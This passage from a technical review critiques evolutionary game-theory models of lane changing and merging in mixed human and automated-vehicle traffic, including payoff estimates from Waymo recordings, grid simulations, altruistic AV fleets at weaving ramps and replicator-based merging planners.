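| Share of AVs | 20%, 50% or 80% | highest at 50% |
| Times the vehicles change places per 100 steps | 0, 2 or 4 | rises with more changes |

When they varied one setting, they kept the others at a distance of 2 cells, K = 2, 50% AVs and no changes of place. A vehicle away from the edges has 4, 12 or 24 neighbours within a distance of 1, 2 or 3 cells, respectively.

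Cooperation among HDVs increased at every share of AVs, and it increased most when there were few AVs. When 80% of vehicles were AVs, nearly all AVs ended up cooperating. When only 20% were AVs and vehicles did not change places, cooperation among AVs stayed near its starting level. Chung and colleagues attribute the peak at 50% to a shortage of role models, because vehicles of the rarer type have too few of their own type to copy. The shortage can't be severe at the standard distance, because when a type makes up a fifth of the population, a vehicle with 12 neighbours has a 93% chance of having at least one neighbour of that type. The scattering of the rarer type into small clusters may matter more, because behaviour can't spread from one cluster to another.

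The results for roads full of AVs also rest on the least evidence. The recordings contain no encounters between two AVs, so Chung and colleagues assume that an AV's payoffs are the same whichever type of vehicle it meets. When 80% of vehicles are AVs, about 64% of random pairs consist of two AVs. Even the payoffs for AV lane changers facing human followers come from only 533 events, and the AV defected while the follower cooperated in just 35 of those.

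### Why the grid inherits the problem

Adding the same number to R and T can change which habit spreads on a grid, though not in a fully mixed population. Drivers' choices don't determine this number, so the simulation depends partly on something they leave open. The number should matter least when drivers have 24 neighbours or change places often, because the grid is then closer to a fully mixed population. Cooperation was strongest in those settings, so this number is unlikely to be the only reason it spread.

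The size of the payoffs matters in every setting because the Fermi rule divides payoff differences by K. If λ were 10 for human drivers facing each other, the same choices would imply payoffs about one eighth as large for lane changers and one fifth as large for followers. The probability that a driver copies a lane changer who had earned one unit more on the old scale would then fall from 62% to 52%. Cooperation would spread much more slowly, and a run of 200 steps might end before it had spread far. The balance between the roles would also shift. The simulation averages each driver's payoffs from the two roles, but the data do not show that one unit is worth the same in both.

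It is surprising that cooperation spreads on the grid. In the encounters between human drivers, lane changers cooperated 57% of the time and followers 25%. If all these encounters had the same payoffs, and the advantage of cooperating didn't depend on what the other driver did, these rates and the published values of λ would imply that cooperating raises a lane changer's payoff by 0.23 and lowers a follower's by 0.57. The average is a loss of 0.17, so cooperation would die out. Its spread must be due to something this calculation leaves out, which could be differences between events, differences between facing a cooperator and facing a defector, or the undetermined part of R and T.

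Averaged over the two roles, the payoffs in the printed event are R = −1.00, S = 0.97, T = −1.19 and P = 0. Cooperating is therefore better by 0.19 against a cooperator and by 0.97 against a defector. At K = 2 drivers respond roughly in proportion to such differences, so a minority of events like this one could outweigh many in which defecting is slightly better. Taken literally, the payoffs also mean that drivers would be worse off if everybody cooperated than if everybody defected, but adding 2 to both R and T would reverse that conclusion without changing any predicted choice.

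### The quantum repair

In *Evolution of Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, Chung, Radvand and Talebpour (2026) used the payoffs to simulate a grid of only human drivers. Cooperation rose to nearly 100%, whereas only 42% of the recorded human drivers cooperated. They consider this a contradiction and attribute it to evolutionary game theory's assumption that drivers choose independently.

There are simpler explanations. The 42% is an average of 58% for lane changers and 26% for followers in one period, and data from a single period can't show that a mix is stable. The payoffs also reproduce the observed rates quite well in the model that Chung and colleagues used to estimate them. The contradiction appears only when noisy choice is replaced by imitation, which tends to eliminate the less successful habit.

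Chung, Radvand and Talebpour instead borrow a formula from quantum game theory. They don't suggest that drivers are quantum objects, and use the mathematics to represent shared norms. An "entanglement" parameter, here called b, mixes the payoffs:

R′ = (1 − b)R + bP

S′ = (1 − b)S + bT

T′ = (1 − b)T + bS

P′ = (1 − b)P + bR.

This is equivalent to giving both drivers, with probability b, the payoffs for the opposite of what they chose. At b = 0 the game is unchanged. As b rises from 0 to 1, cooperation on the grid falls from nearly 100% to almost zero, and it matches the observed 42% when b is about 0.52. The paper presents this match as confirmation that hidden correlations govern human lane changing.

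A value near one half would be expected in any case. At b = 0.5, R′ equals P′ and S′ equals T′, so cooperating and defecting differ only in name. In a mixed population,

f<sub>C</sub> − f<sub>D</sub> = ½(R + P − S − T)(2x − 1).

If S + T is greater than R + P, the population settles at x = ½, whatever the exact payoffs. A value of b slightly above 0.5 could therefore produce 42% in almost any game of this kind. At b = 0.52, drivers' choices are reversed 52% of the time, so about half of the actions an observer saw would be cooperative, rather than 42%.

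### What the recordings leave out

The three researchers behind the 2025 study also helped test the dataset. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (Zhang, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared it with helicopter footage of driverless taxis in Phoenix from January 2023. The paper measured how similar pairs of lane changes were, after aligning them in time and correcting for errors in the footage. The 13 lane changes from Phoenix differed more from 200 in the dataset than those 200 differed from one another.

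The reported probability of such a result by chance is 0.0086. The true uncertainty is greater, because the test treats the 2,600 comparisons as independent although they involve only 13 Phoenix lane changes. Zhang and colleagues give less weight to this probability than to the size of the difference.

The evidence about human drivers at traffic lights is firmer. In the dataset, the second car in a queue crossed the stop line 2.89 seconds after the first on average, compared with 2.31 seconds in an earlier study that used cameras at three American intersections. Across the tests, short time gaps and sharp braking were too rare in the dataset.

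Zhang and colleagues can't separate several possible causes. Waymo's software smooths each vehicle's path using both earlier and later frames, which can hide sudden movements. All the driving dates from before 2021, and the streets differ from those in Phoenix. Smoothing would be a particular problem for the clustering, because eight of its 14 features describe peaks or fluctuations in speed and acceleration. Chung and colleagues therefore present their work as a method, not as findings about traffic.

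The AVs have changed too, so the 69% and 33% cooperation rates apply to older software. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reported from San Francisco that the company's cars, long known for extreme caution, now made illegal U-turns and accelerated hard when the light turned green.

Chung and colleagues included only completed lane changes, as they acknowledge, and this limits their results for human drivers as much as for AVs. Their data omit followers who close the gap and keep the other car out, and lane changers who give up and wait. A follower who "defects" in this dataset speeds up behind a car that got in anyway, so P leaves out the encounters in which refusal worked. Lane changers choose between a gentle and an abrupt lane change, not between waiting and pushing in. Earlier models defined the dilemma by the options missing here,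 blocking and waiting.

### Other estimates from recorded driving

*Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026) includes drivers who stayed in their lane. Inverse reinforcement learning infers people's goals from their actions. Song searched the highD recordings of German motorways for moments when a driver could have cut in, meaning that the next lane had a gap of 1 to 4.5 seconds, the difference in speed was moderate, and the driver was near the gap for at least a second. Song counted a case as a cut-in if the driver completed a lane change within the next three seconds, and as staying otherwise. About 21.5% of the cases were cut-ins.

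This restores the missing cases but doesn't show why drivers stayed in their lane. A driver who was blocked by the follower gets the same label as one who never wanted to change lanes.

Song also uses quantal response, but in the three most successful versions of the model, the lane changer's payoffs for cutting in and for staying don't depend on whether the follower yields, so the lane changer is in effect deciding alone. If cutting in is defection, then R = S and T = P. The condition R > S therefore always fails, and no event can be a social dilemma.

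The weights are also not a reliable guide to what drivers value. Song allows each to lie between −2 and 2, and interprets several of them as measures of drivers' priorities. In the simplest version, the weight on safety when cutting in and the weights on comfort and efficiency when staying are all exactly 2.000, the upper limit, so the limit determined their size. However, Song handles λ more transparently than Chung and colleagues do, by treating it as part of the weights instead of estimating it separately.

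The most accurate version was right in 76.4% of cases, less than the 78.5% that always predicting "stay" would achieve. Song accepted this to catch more cut-ins, and gave them extra weight when fitting the model, so it often overestimates the chance of a cut-in. That may be sensible for a warning system, but payoffs fitted this way would exaggerate how attractive cutting in is, and an evolutionary model that used them would have too many defectors.

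Another approach is to build payoffs from physical quantities. Arbis and Dixit (2019) fitted a quantal response model to merging traffic, allowing for drivers' errors of perception. *Modeling bounded rationality in discretionary lane change with the quantal response equilibrium* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to optional lane changes. As Song describes the model, each driver's payoff combines the acceleration that a car-following model predicts with the braking needed to avoid a crash. The payoffs can be calculated for all four combinations of choices, so R and P are on the same scale and can be compared. Which is larger depends on the weights for acceleration and safety, which Wang and colleagues set by a statistical formula, not from drivers' choices.

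How well such a model transfers to other roads is uncertain. It was right in over 91.5% of cases on the American recordings used to develop it. Song reports that on highD it found 39% of the cut-ins, and that only 4.4% of its cut-in predictions were correct. These two figures can't both come from data in which 21.5% of cases were cut-ins, because even if the model had wrongly predicted a cut-in for every driver who stayed, almost 10% of its cut-in predictions would have been correct.

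Researchers could combine the two approaches by measuring the time lost, the hardest braking and the narrowest margin for each driver in all four combinations of choices, then using drivers' choices only to estimate how much weight they give each quantity. If the same weights applied in every combination, R and P would become comparable, because both would be weighted sums of the same quantities. The recordings would have to include refused and abandoned lane changes so that researchers could measure what happens when neither driver gives way.

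## What changes when automated vehicles join the traffic?

The Waymo cars in Chung and colleagues' recordings cooperated more often than human drivers did, but they didn't learn to do so by copying other cars. An automated vehicle's maker decides how it drives, and can change a whole fleet at once with a software update. Automated vehicles may also be easy to exploit, because people can learn that these cars always give way.

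A fleet of automated vehicles (AVs) with a fixed strategy acts like the core of permanent cooperators in Paissan and Abramson's town. Its effect on human drivers depends on the game. Suppose that 20% of vehicles are AVs that always cooperate, and that human drivers copy each other in the three games from the section on replicator dynamics.

| Game | Without AVs | With 20% cooperative AVs |
|---|---|---|
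| Prisoner's Dilemma | no human cooperates | no human cooperates |
| Chicken | a third of humans cooperate | a sixth of humans cooperate |
| Stag Hunt | cooperation spreads if more than a third of humans start out cooperating | cooperation spreads if more than a sixth do |

In Chicken and the Stag Hunt, the critical value of one third applies to the share of cooperators in all traffic, so AVs that cooperate count toward it. In Chicken, they make human drivers less cooperative, and no human would cooperate once AVs made up more than a third of traffic. In the Stag Hunt, the same AVs can help bring all human drivers to cooperate.

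Rahmati and Talebpour published an evolutionary framework for mixed traffic in 2021. Chung and colleagues point out that its payoffs for automated and human-driven vehicles were assumed rather than estimated from real driving. The payoffs in the next two models were also assumed.

### When AVs always give way

*How Can Autonomous Road Vehicles Coexist with Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Bitar, Watling and Romano, 2022) models two vehicles that meet at a junction. Each either "facilitates" the encounter or "escalates" it to force its way through first. Going first is worth 1, and each vehicle has right of way half the time, so two facilitators get 0.5 each, minus the cost of the encounter. Automated vehicles have lower costs because no driver has to concentrate. With facilitating counted as cooperation, the printed payoffs are as follows.

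| Encounter | R | S | T | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human meeting human | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0.35 | −0.65 |
| AV meeting AV | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.45 | −0.35 |
| Human meeting AV | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| AV meeting human | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.45 | −0.65 |

The first two rows are Chicken games in which half of the vehicles facilitate. Humans treat AVs differently because Bitar and colleagues assume that when a human and an AV both escalate, the human goes first 80% of the time. The human then does better by escalating whatever the AV does, and the AV's best reply is always to give way.

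This assumption is barely strong enough to produce the result. If humans won fewer than 75% of these contests, they would do better to give way to an AV that did not yield. The encounter would then be a game of Chicken for both sides, and traffic could settle on a convention in which AVs go first.

In this model, AVs spread through sales. Their average payoff is −0.20 when they are rare and 0.05 when they are common, compared with −0.15 and 0.35 for human drivers. Because AVs have the lower payoff whatever their share of traffic, they never become established.

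Bitar and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is communication between AVs, which lets them always facilitate with each other and earn 0.30. If a is the share of AVs, the averages become

AVs: 0.30a − 0.20(1 − a)

humans: 0.35a − 0.15(1 − a).

AVs are still 0.05 behind humans whatever their share of traffic, so communication alone would not be enough. The second remedy, a subsidy, raises the AVs' average to −0.09 when they are rare, putting them ahead of humans. The subsidy shrinks as AVs spread and stops when they reach half of all vehicles. Bitar and colleagues find a stable mix at about 50% AVs, but this is simply the point where the subsidy ends.

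Even the foothold for subsidized AVs is doubtful, because three of the four payoffs for humans meeting humans are 0.1 lower than the paper's list of rewards and costs implies. With the listed values, humans would average a payoff of 0.01 among themselves, and the subsidized AVs would still lose to them. Bitar and colleagues describe their numbers as illustrative. Their model also assumes that people choose a car by how it fares at junctions, which probably matters little compared with its price.

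### Safety in numbers

A city could introduce AVs in one district, where they would mostly meet each other instead of meeting human drivers at random. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Spatial Parameters in Modelling the Evolutionary Interaction* (Bitar, Watling and Romano, 2023) tests this on a grid of 50 by 50 regions, each with one dominant type of vehicle. In each generation, a vehicle from every region makes six moves through nearby regions and plays once in each. Each region then adopts the type with the highest total payoff among itself and its eight neighbours. The totals carry over from one generation to the next, so an early lead takes a long time to overturn.

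All vehicles escalate half of the time, which gives the following average payoffs per encounter.

| | Against an AV | Against an HDV |
|---|---|---|
| AV | 0.300 (scenario A) or 0.325 (scenario B) | 0.025 |
| HDV | 0.325 | 0.150 |

In a fully mixed population, humans would do better than AVs at any share of AVs in scenario A, and at any share below 100% in scenario B. On the grid, a human at the edge of an AV cluster who meets both types equally often gets an average payoff of 0.24, while an AV in the same position gets 0.16. But an AV deep inside the cluster averages at least 0.30, more than either, so neighboring regions copy it, and a cluster with a large enough interior can survive.

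Bitar and colleagues ran 162 simulations of 300 generations each, starting with 1%, 5% or 10% AVs. For each setting, the table shows the number of runs, out of nine, in which AVs survived.

| What they varied | Settings | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the cluster | centre, edge, corner | 3, 4, 6 | 6, 6, 6 |
| Number of clusters | one, three, six | 3, 0, 0 | 6, 4, 0 |
| Distance AVs travel | two, four, six regions | 6, 3, 1 | 7, 6, 6 |

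Splitting the AVs into several clusters or sending them further from home exposed them to more human drivers. Placing a cluster in a corner helped in scenario A because human drivers could reach it from fewer sides, but in scenario B the boundary also limited the AVs' growth. Under the standard conditions of scenario B, a cluster needed at least about 40 regions to survive. Only one of the runs that started with 1% AVs succeeded, and its AVs stayed within two regions of home.

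The practical suggestion is to begin with something like a fleet of automated shuttles on a circular route in a town centre, perhaps with a ban on other through traffic. Bitar and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't validate the payoffs, but argue that the differences between payoffs matter more than their values. Those differences would still need measuring. Scenarios A and B differ by only 0.025 in one payoff, yet the number of surviving populations in the cluster experiment rises from three to ten.

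### Altruistic AVs at a weaving ramp

In Bitar and colleagues' models, the number of AVs changes but their driving style is fixed. *Agent-Based Evolutionary Dynamics for Mixed Autonomy Weaving Ramps* (Paul, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes the share of AVs and lets every vehicle adjust its choice of lane.

A weaving ramp is a short stretch of motorway where entering and exiting cars have to cross each other's paths. Through traffic in lane 1, next to the ramps, can stay there or bypass the conflict by moving to lane 2. If x is the share of these cars that stay, their delays are

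cost of staying = K<sub>S</sub>x + B<sub>S</sub>

cost of bypassing = K<sub>B</sub>(1 − x) + B<sub>B</sub>,

where

K<sub>S</sub> = αt<sub>1</sub> + m<sub>1</sub>(n<sub>enter</sub> + ωn<sub>exit</sub>) and B<sub>S</sub> = t<sub>1</sub>(n<sub>enter</sub> + βn<sub>exit</sub>)

K<sub>B</sub> = γt<sub>2</sub> + m<sub>2</sub>(δn<sub>exit</sub> + ρn<sub>2</sub>) and B<sub>B</sub> = t<sub>2</sub>n<sub>2</sub>.

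Here t and m are the costs of travelling and merging in each lane. The shares of traffic that enter, exit and drive through in lane 2 are n<sub>enter</sub>, n<sub>exit</sub> and n<sub>2</sub>. The Greek letters are weights that earlier work fitted to detailed traffic simulations.

Each option gets slower as more cars choose it, so selfish drivers settle where the two delays are equal:

x<sub>0</sub> = (K<sub>B</sub> + B<sub>B</sub> − B<sub>S</sub>) / (K<sub>S</sub> + K<sub>B</sub>).

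Paul and colleagues study cases where this share is too low for traffic as a whole. Bypassing cars slow lane 2, and drivers ignore that harm when they choose whether to bypass. Staying in lane is therefore the considerate choice, as it was on Tanimoto and colleagues' ring.

The operator of an AV fleet sets an altruism angle θ between 0° and 90°, a device from psychological research on social value orientation, meaning how much people care about others' results compared with their own. An AV minimizes

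cos θ × own delay + sin θ × marginal social cost,

where the marginal social cost is the increase in everybody's total delay when one more car takes that lane. A selfish vehicle has an angle of 0°, and all human drivers in the model do. Even an AV at 90° is not self-sacrificing. The total includes its own delay, so it simply counts that delay the same as anyone else's. At 45° it gives other people's delay half the weight of its own.

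Each vehicle i stays in lane 1 with probability s<sub>i</sub>, which changes in every step by

η × s<sub>i</sub>(1 − s<sub>i</sub>) × (weighted cost of bypassing − weighted cost of staying).

The update rule applies the replicator equation to one vehicle's probability of choosing a lane, instead of to the share of a population that chooses it. Vehicles don't imitate each other, but each needs the cost of both lanes, including the one it didn't take. The simulations have 1,000 vehicles, and most use a step size η of 0.08.

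### Does the ramp settle down?

Paul and colleagues prove that the share of cars that stay converges to a single value. They add up the changes for all vehicles and assume that every s<sub>i</sub> remains close to the average, x. This "homogenization closure" reduces the thousand equations to one:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(1 − p)Δ<sub>0</sub>(x) + pΔ<sub>θ</sub>(x)],

where p is the share of AVs among the cars that choose a lane, and Δ<sub>0</sub> and Δ<sub>θ</sub> are the advantages of staying for a human and for an AV. Both advantages shrink as more cars stay, so the expression in square brackets equals zero at no more than one value of x. Below that value x rises, and above it x falls. Paul and colleagues express this with a potential function, a hill with a single peak that the traffic always climbs.

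The single equation assumes that every vehicle's probability of staying remains close to the average. This assumption fails when the payoffs favor different choices for humans and AVs. At that equation's equilibrium for a mixed fleet, humans still gain by bypassing, while the AVs' payoffs still favor staying. Under the rule for individual vehicles, the humans' probabilities of staying therefore keep falling and the AVs' keep rising.

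The three phases that Paul and colleagues report depend on humans and AVs behaving differently. The phases come from an earlier analysis of the same ramp, and the simulation reproduces them. Suppose that 30% of cars stay when all drivers are selfish, that 50% would be best, and that the AVs are fully altruistic.

| Share of AVs | Who stays in lane 1 | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| up to 30% | all AVs, and enough humans to make 30% | the same as without AVs |
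| 30% to 50% | all AVs and no humans | falls as the share of AVs rises |
| above 50% | most AVs at first, a smaller part of them later, and no humans | stays at its minimum |

In the first phase, human drivers cancel out the AVs' altruism. Each AV that stays in lane 1 slows it slightly, so one more human moves to lane 2. Cooperative AVs produced the same pattern in Chicken, and it can occur even if human drivers don't know which cars are automated. The single equation lacks this phase. With 15% AVs, it predicts that about 35% of cars would stay in lane 1, an improvement that the rule for individual vehicles does not produce. The proof therefore describes all-human traffic well but leaves out the main obstacle to an altruistic fleet when there are few AVs.

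For all-human traffic, the simulation, the formula for x<sub>0</sub> and a separate simulation in the traffic program SUMO agreed to within 1–2%. This shows that the simple cost functions can reproduce the results of a more detailed model, but it is not evidence about real ramps.

### Who pays for the altruism

In the first phase, both lanes are equally slow for through traffic, so altruism neither delays AVs nor improves traffic. Above 30% in the example, staying takes longer than bypassing, so the AVs that stay lose time to improve traffic, while human drivers get the faster lane.

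Paul and colleagues measure how unevenly delay falls on vehicles with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every vehicle bears the same amount and close to 1 when one vehicle bears it all. The coefficient was very low both with a fully altruistic fleet (about 0.014) and with fleets of mixed angles (0.009). It would be 0.014 if, for example, half of the vehicles shared 51.4% of the delay equally and the other half shared the rest equally.

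A small burden could still matter if the same owners bear it on every trip. The operator fixes the altruism angle, so the simulation can't show whether altruistic cars would survive competition. Buyers who compared travel times would prefer a selfish AV, and if they could choose the angle, the fleet could drift back towards the first phase. A rule requiring all manufacturers to use the same angle would prevent this.

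### Replicator equations inside the car

Some engineers use evolutionary game theory to make an AV's decisions instead of predicting how traffic will change. In Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving*, an AV on a slip road chooses between merging and yielding, and a car on the main road chooses between accelerating and yielding. For car i facing car j, the payoff function combines efficiency, comfort and safety:

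J<sub>i</sub> = ωt<sub>i</sub> + (1 − ω)a<sub>i</sub>² + c|a<sub>i</sub> + a<sub>j</sub>|.

Its parts are as follows:

- The time to reach the merging point is t<sub>i</sub> = d<sub>j</sub>/v<sub>j</sub> − T for a car that goes first and d<sub>j</sub>/v<sub>j</sub> + T for one that yields. Here d<sub>j</sub> and v<sub>j</sub> are the other car's distance and speed, and T is a safe time gap.
- The average acceleration needed to arrive at that time is a<sub>i</sub> = 2(d<sub>i</sub> − v<sub>i</sub>t<sub>i</sub>)/t<sub>i</sub>².
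- The conflict weight c is 1 if both cars try to go first or both yield, and 0 otherwise.
- The driving style ω lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more aggressive drivers.

All three terms are costs, so their signs have to be reversed before they go into a replicator equation. The paper doesn't make this step explicit. If both cars are 100 metres from the merging point and travelling at 10 m/s, T is two seconds and ω is 0.5, a car's costs are as follows:

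| | The other car yields | The other car goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Go first | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Yield | 6.6 | 6.0 |

Going first gives a better payoff whatever the other car does, so in the evolutionarily stable outcome both cars try to go first. The conflict penalty lowers the payoff for going first by only 1.25, while yielding takes four extra seconds, which lower the payoff by 2. ω must be below about 0.36 for the penalty to make a driver yield to an opponent who insists on going first. The planner would not cause a crash here, because it merges only when the other car yields in the stable outcome. But the example shows how much the result depends on adding seconds to squared accelerations.

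The AV also has to estimate the other driver's style, ω. It starts by assuming ω could be anywhere between 0 and 1, then speeds up a little and narrows the range according to whether the other car slows down. In one simulated test, the AV accelerated after two seconds. The nearest car behind sped up half a second later to keep it out, so the AV merged in front of a more cautious driver further back.

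Liu and colleagues compared their planner with three others in 100 simulated tests. The first looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither car would gain by changing its choice alone. The second treats one car as the leader and the other as the follower. The third is based on a potential game, in which one function captures every player's incentives.

| Measure | Evolutionary | Nash | Leader–follower | Potential game |
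|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average jerk (m/s³) | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Final speed of a main-road car (m/s) | 9.12 | 8.75 | 8.41 | 7.88 |
| Tests with a collision | 0% | 0% | 1% | 6% |
| Average time to collision (s) | 6.22 | 4.51 | 5.85 | 5.45 |

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and passengers feel it as jolting. The evolutionary planner did best or equal best on every measure. However, Liu and colleagues infer social acceptance from these measures and asked no drivers what they thought. The simulated drivers also follow a fixed formula, so they can't grow tired of AVs that cut in. If many AVs singled out cautious drivers in this way, considerate driving would become worse for humans, because it would more often earn them the payoff S from the earlier games.

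### Two other planners

Lu, Tian and Lin (2025), in *Adaptive Evolutionary Framework for Safe, Efficient, and Cooperative Autonomous Vehicle Interactions*, simulate four AVs with no human drivers. At each step, an AV either imitates the most successful vehicle nearby or "mutates" by trying speeds up to 2 m/s above or below its own and keeping the best. A "causal" score, based on the correlation between a vehicle's past positions and its reward, affects which of the two it does. The method doesn't use a replicator equation.

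On a single-lane road, this method averaged about 1.5 collisions per run over 100 random starts, against 2.8 without the causal score, 3.6 for a leader–follower game and 4.5 for a Nash game. The published formulas don't explain the improvement, because they correlate past positions with a single repeated reward value, and correlation with a constant is undefined. The safety reward is a constant divided by the distance to the next car, so it rewards driving closer unless that constant is negative. The program may well differ from the printed equations.

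In *Modeling of lane-changing behaviors of human-machine co-driving vehicles*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use two replicator equations, one for lane changers and one for followers, for each of the four pairings of humans and AVs. The payoffs add up scores for safety, efficiency and comfort, plus fatigue for humans and energy saving for AVs. They calculated the scores from 500 lane changes that a drone filmed where a slip road joins an urban expressway.

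In every pairing, two outcomes were stable. Either the lane changer moves over and the follower gives way, or neither does, as in a Stag Hunt with two roles. Human lane changers gain by moving over if at least 59% of followers give way, and automated ones if at least 88% do. Human followers gain by giving way if at least 87% of lane changers move over, and automated ones if at least 72% do.

The dangerous combination, in which the lane changer moves over and the follower refuses to make room, is stable in four of the sixteen possible cases that Yao and colleagues list. They nevertheless conclude that it can never last, which is true only with the payoffs they calculated from the recordings. They also attribute the more varied behaviour of humans to experience and mood, neither of which is in the equations.

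When two outcomes are stable, the planner picks the one with the higher total score. With the measured payoffs, the lane changer stays in its lane and the follower does not give way. But the filmed lane changers were on a slip road and had to merge, so a car that followed this plan would never get onto the expressway.

### An equation for years and a decision in seconds

The replicator equation describes how habits spread through a large population whose members have had many encounters, so using it to model a single lane change, which takes about four seconds, needs some justification.

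Liu and colleagues appeal to bounded rationality, writing that Nash and leader–follower games require perfectly rational players, and that replicator equations can describe how people adjust to each other through repeated interaction. Yao and colleagues also appeal to it, adding that tired drivers don't reason perfectly. Both points are fair criticisms of classical game theory, but neither shows that drivers adjust in the way the equation describes, or that they could do so within one encounter.

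Liu and colleagues' planner calculates only the end point of the adjustment process, and repeats the calculation every second as the cars move. The outcome "AV merges, other car yields" is stable if the AV would lose by yielding instead and the other driver would lose by accelerating instead. Neither driver would then gain by changing alone, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, and fully rational players with the same payoffs could also settle on it. The good test results must therefore come from something other than the adjustment process, probably the payoff function or the estimate of driving style. That estimate does adapt within seconds, but it isn't part of the replicator equation.

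Yao and colleagues track how strategies change over time, and the strategies take roughly 20 to 50 seconds to settle. But in their model, an encounter begins only when the follower is less than three seconds away, so it would end long before the strategies settled. The seconds are also arbitrary, because the payoffs are standardized scores with no natural scale, and multiplying them all by ten would make the strategies follow the same path ten times faster. Paul and colleagues avoid this problem by counting steps. When through traffic in lane 2 suddenly increased, mixed fleets with 40–50% AVs needed 30 to 40 steps to recover, though a step has no fixed length and could be a minute or a day.

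The equation could still help an AV if it described conventions that drivers had developed over years, such as taking turns where two lanes become one. Its payoffs would have to be averages over many merges at that place, whereas the planners use the positions and speeds of two cars at one moment.

*Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic* (2026) rejects the division into cooperation and non-cooperation as too strong an assumption about real drivers. It uses a potential game instead, and reports a field test of this approach. A potential game with a finite number of choices always has at least one equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, so a planner can look for one directly without modeling how a population would reach it.

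### Do people drive differently around AVs?

The models of exploitation assume that people recognize AVs, learn that they give way and then push in. Bitar and colleagues cite 2021 experiments by Karpus and others in which people expected machines to cooperate but rarely cooperated in return. To deter exploitation, other researchers have suggested fitting AVs with loud sirens or water pistols, or giving them a small chance of colliding with people who take advantage. Bitar and colleagues reject such measures as reactions that leave the underlying problem in place.

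Most of the evidence from driving concerns how closely people follow. Chung and colleagues summarize several studies, mostly field experiments with few participants.

| Study | Finding |
|---|---|
| Zhao and others | drivers reacted differently to an AV only if they could see that it was one |
| Mahdinia and others (9 drivers) | traffic behind an AV was steadier and the risk of a crash lower |
| Soni and others (18 drivers) | drivers accepted smaller gaps and kept shorter headways around AVs |
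| Zhang and others (public recordings) | drivers followed AVs at shorter and less variable headways |

Shorter headways suggest that people trust AVs not to brake without reason, which is different from forcing them to yield. Soni and others' finding of smaller gaps is closer to exploitation. In Chung and colleagues' own recordings, however, human drivers changed lanes slightly more gently when the car behind was a Waymo, the opposite of what Bitar and colleagues assume. Drivers could still be exploiting AVs by choosing to move in front of them more often, but recordings of completed lane changes can't show whether they do.

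Zhao and others' result matters for policy because an AV that looks like any other car would be harder to exploit but also harder to trust. In the Stag Hunt, drivers benefit from knowing that the other vehicle will cooperate.

In *Emerging Behavioral Adaptation of Human-Driven Vehicles in Interactions with Automated Vehicles*, Saljoqi, Ceccato and colleagues (2025) recorded 160 people in a driving simulator and used the data to set up simulated human drivers. They then simulated traffic in which 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the vehicles were automated vehicles (AVs). Cautious AVs kept a three-second gap and aggressive ones a one-second gap. As the share of AVs rose, the simulated humans followed more closely and braked more gently, whether the AVs were cautious or aggressive. They changed lanes more often among cautious AVs and less often among aggressive ones.

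Among cautious AVs, the simulated humans' speed relative to the car ahead also increased, which Saljoqi and colleagues suggest may be a sign of exploitation. But the simulated humans follow the same rules throughout and don't learn, and the researchers acknowledge that they left out intentional changes in behaviour. Cautious AVs leave larger gaps, so the simulated humans can change lanes more often, which means adjusting their speed more often. Drivers could therefore cut in more often around a cautious fleet without changing their habits, and a researcher who only counted lane changes might mistake this for learned exploitation.

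Simulator studies that place people among many AVs come closer to testing whether habits change. Saljoqi and colleagues report that 90% of drivers adapted their driving in one such experiment, *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, by Aramrattana, Fu and Selpi. Saljoqi and colleagues also report that Stange and others found shorter headways and lower speeds as the share of cautious AVs rose from 0% to 75%, and that de Zwart and others found shorter headways among aggressive AVs too. Because drivers followed more closely among both kinds of AV, they are probably not just taking advantage of caution.

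Zhang, Ling and Awad (2023), in *Driving Next to Automated Vehicles*, studied a question closer to those in the models. Their online survey presented people with situations based on Chicken and on a public goods game, in which everyone benefits from other people's contributions. They varied whether the other vehicle was automated, how aggressively it drove and how much time people had to decide. However, the answers show only what people intended to do, and respondents faced no risk of a collision.

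None of these experiments lasted long enough to show an evolutionary process. A driver who follows an AV closely on the first day may be reacting to its smooth braking, and may start to cut in only after months of seeing it give way. Aramrattana and colleagues call for long-term observations. These would be most informative in a city where a large fleet changed its driving style on a known date, because researchers could compare how people treated the same cars before and after.
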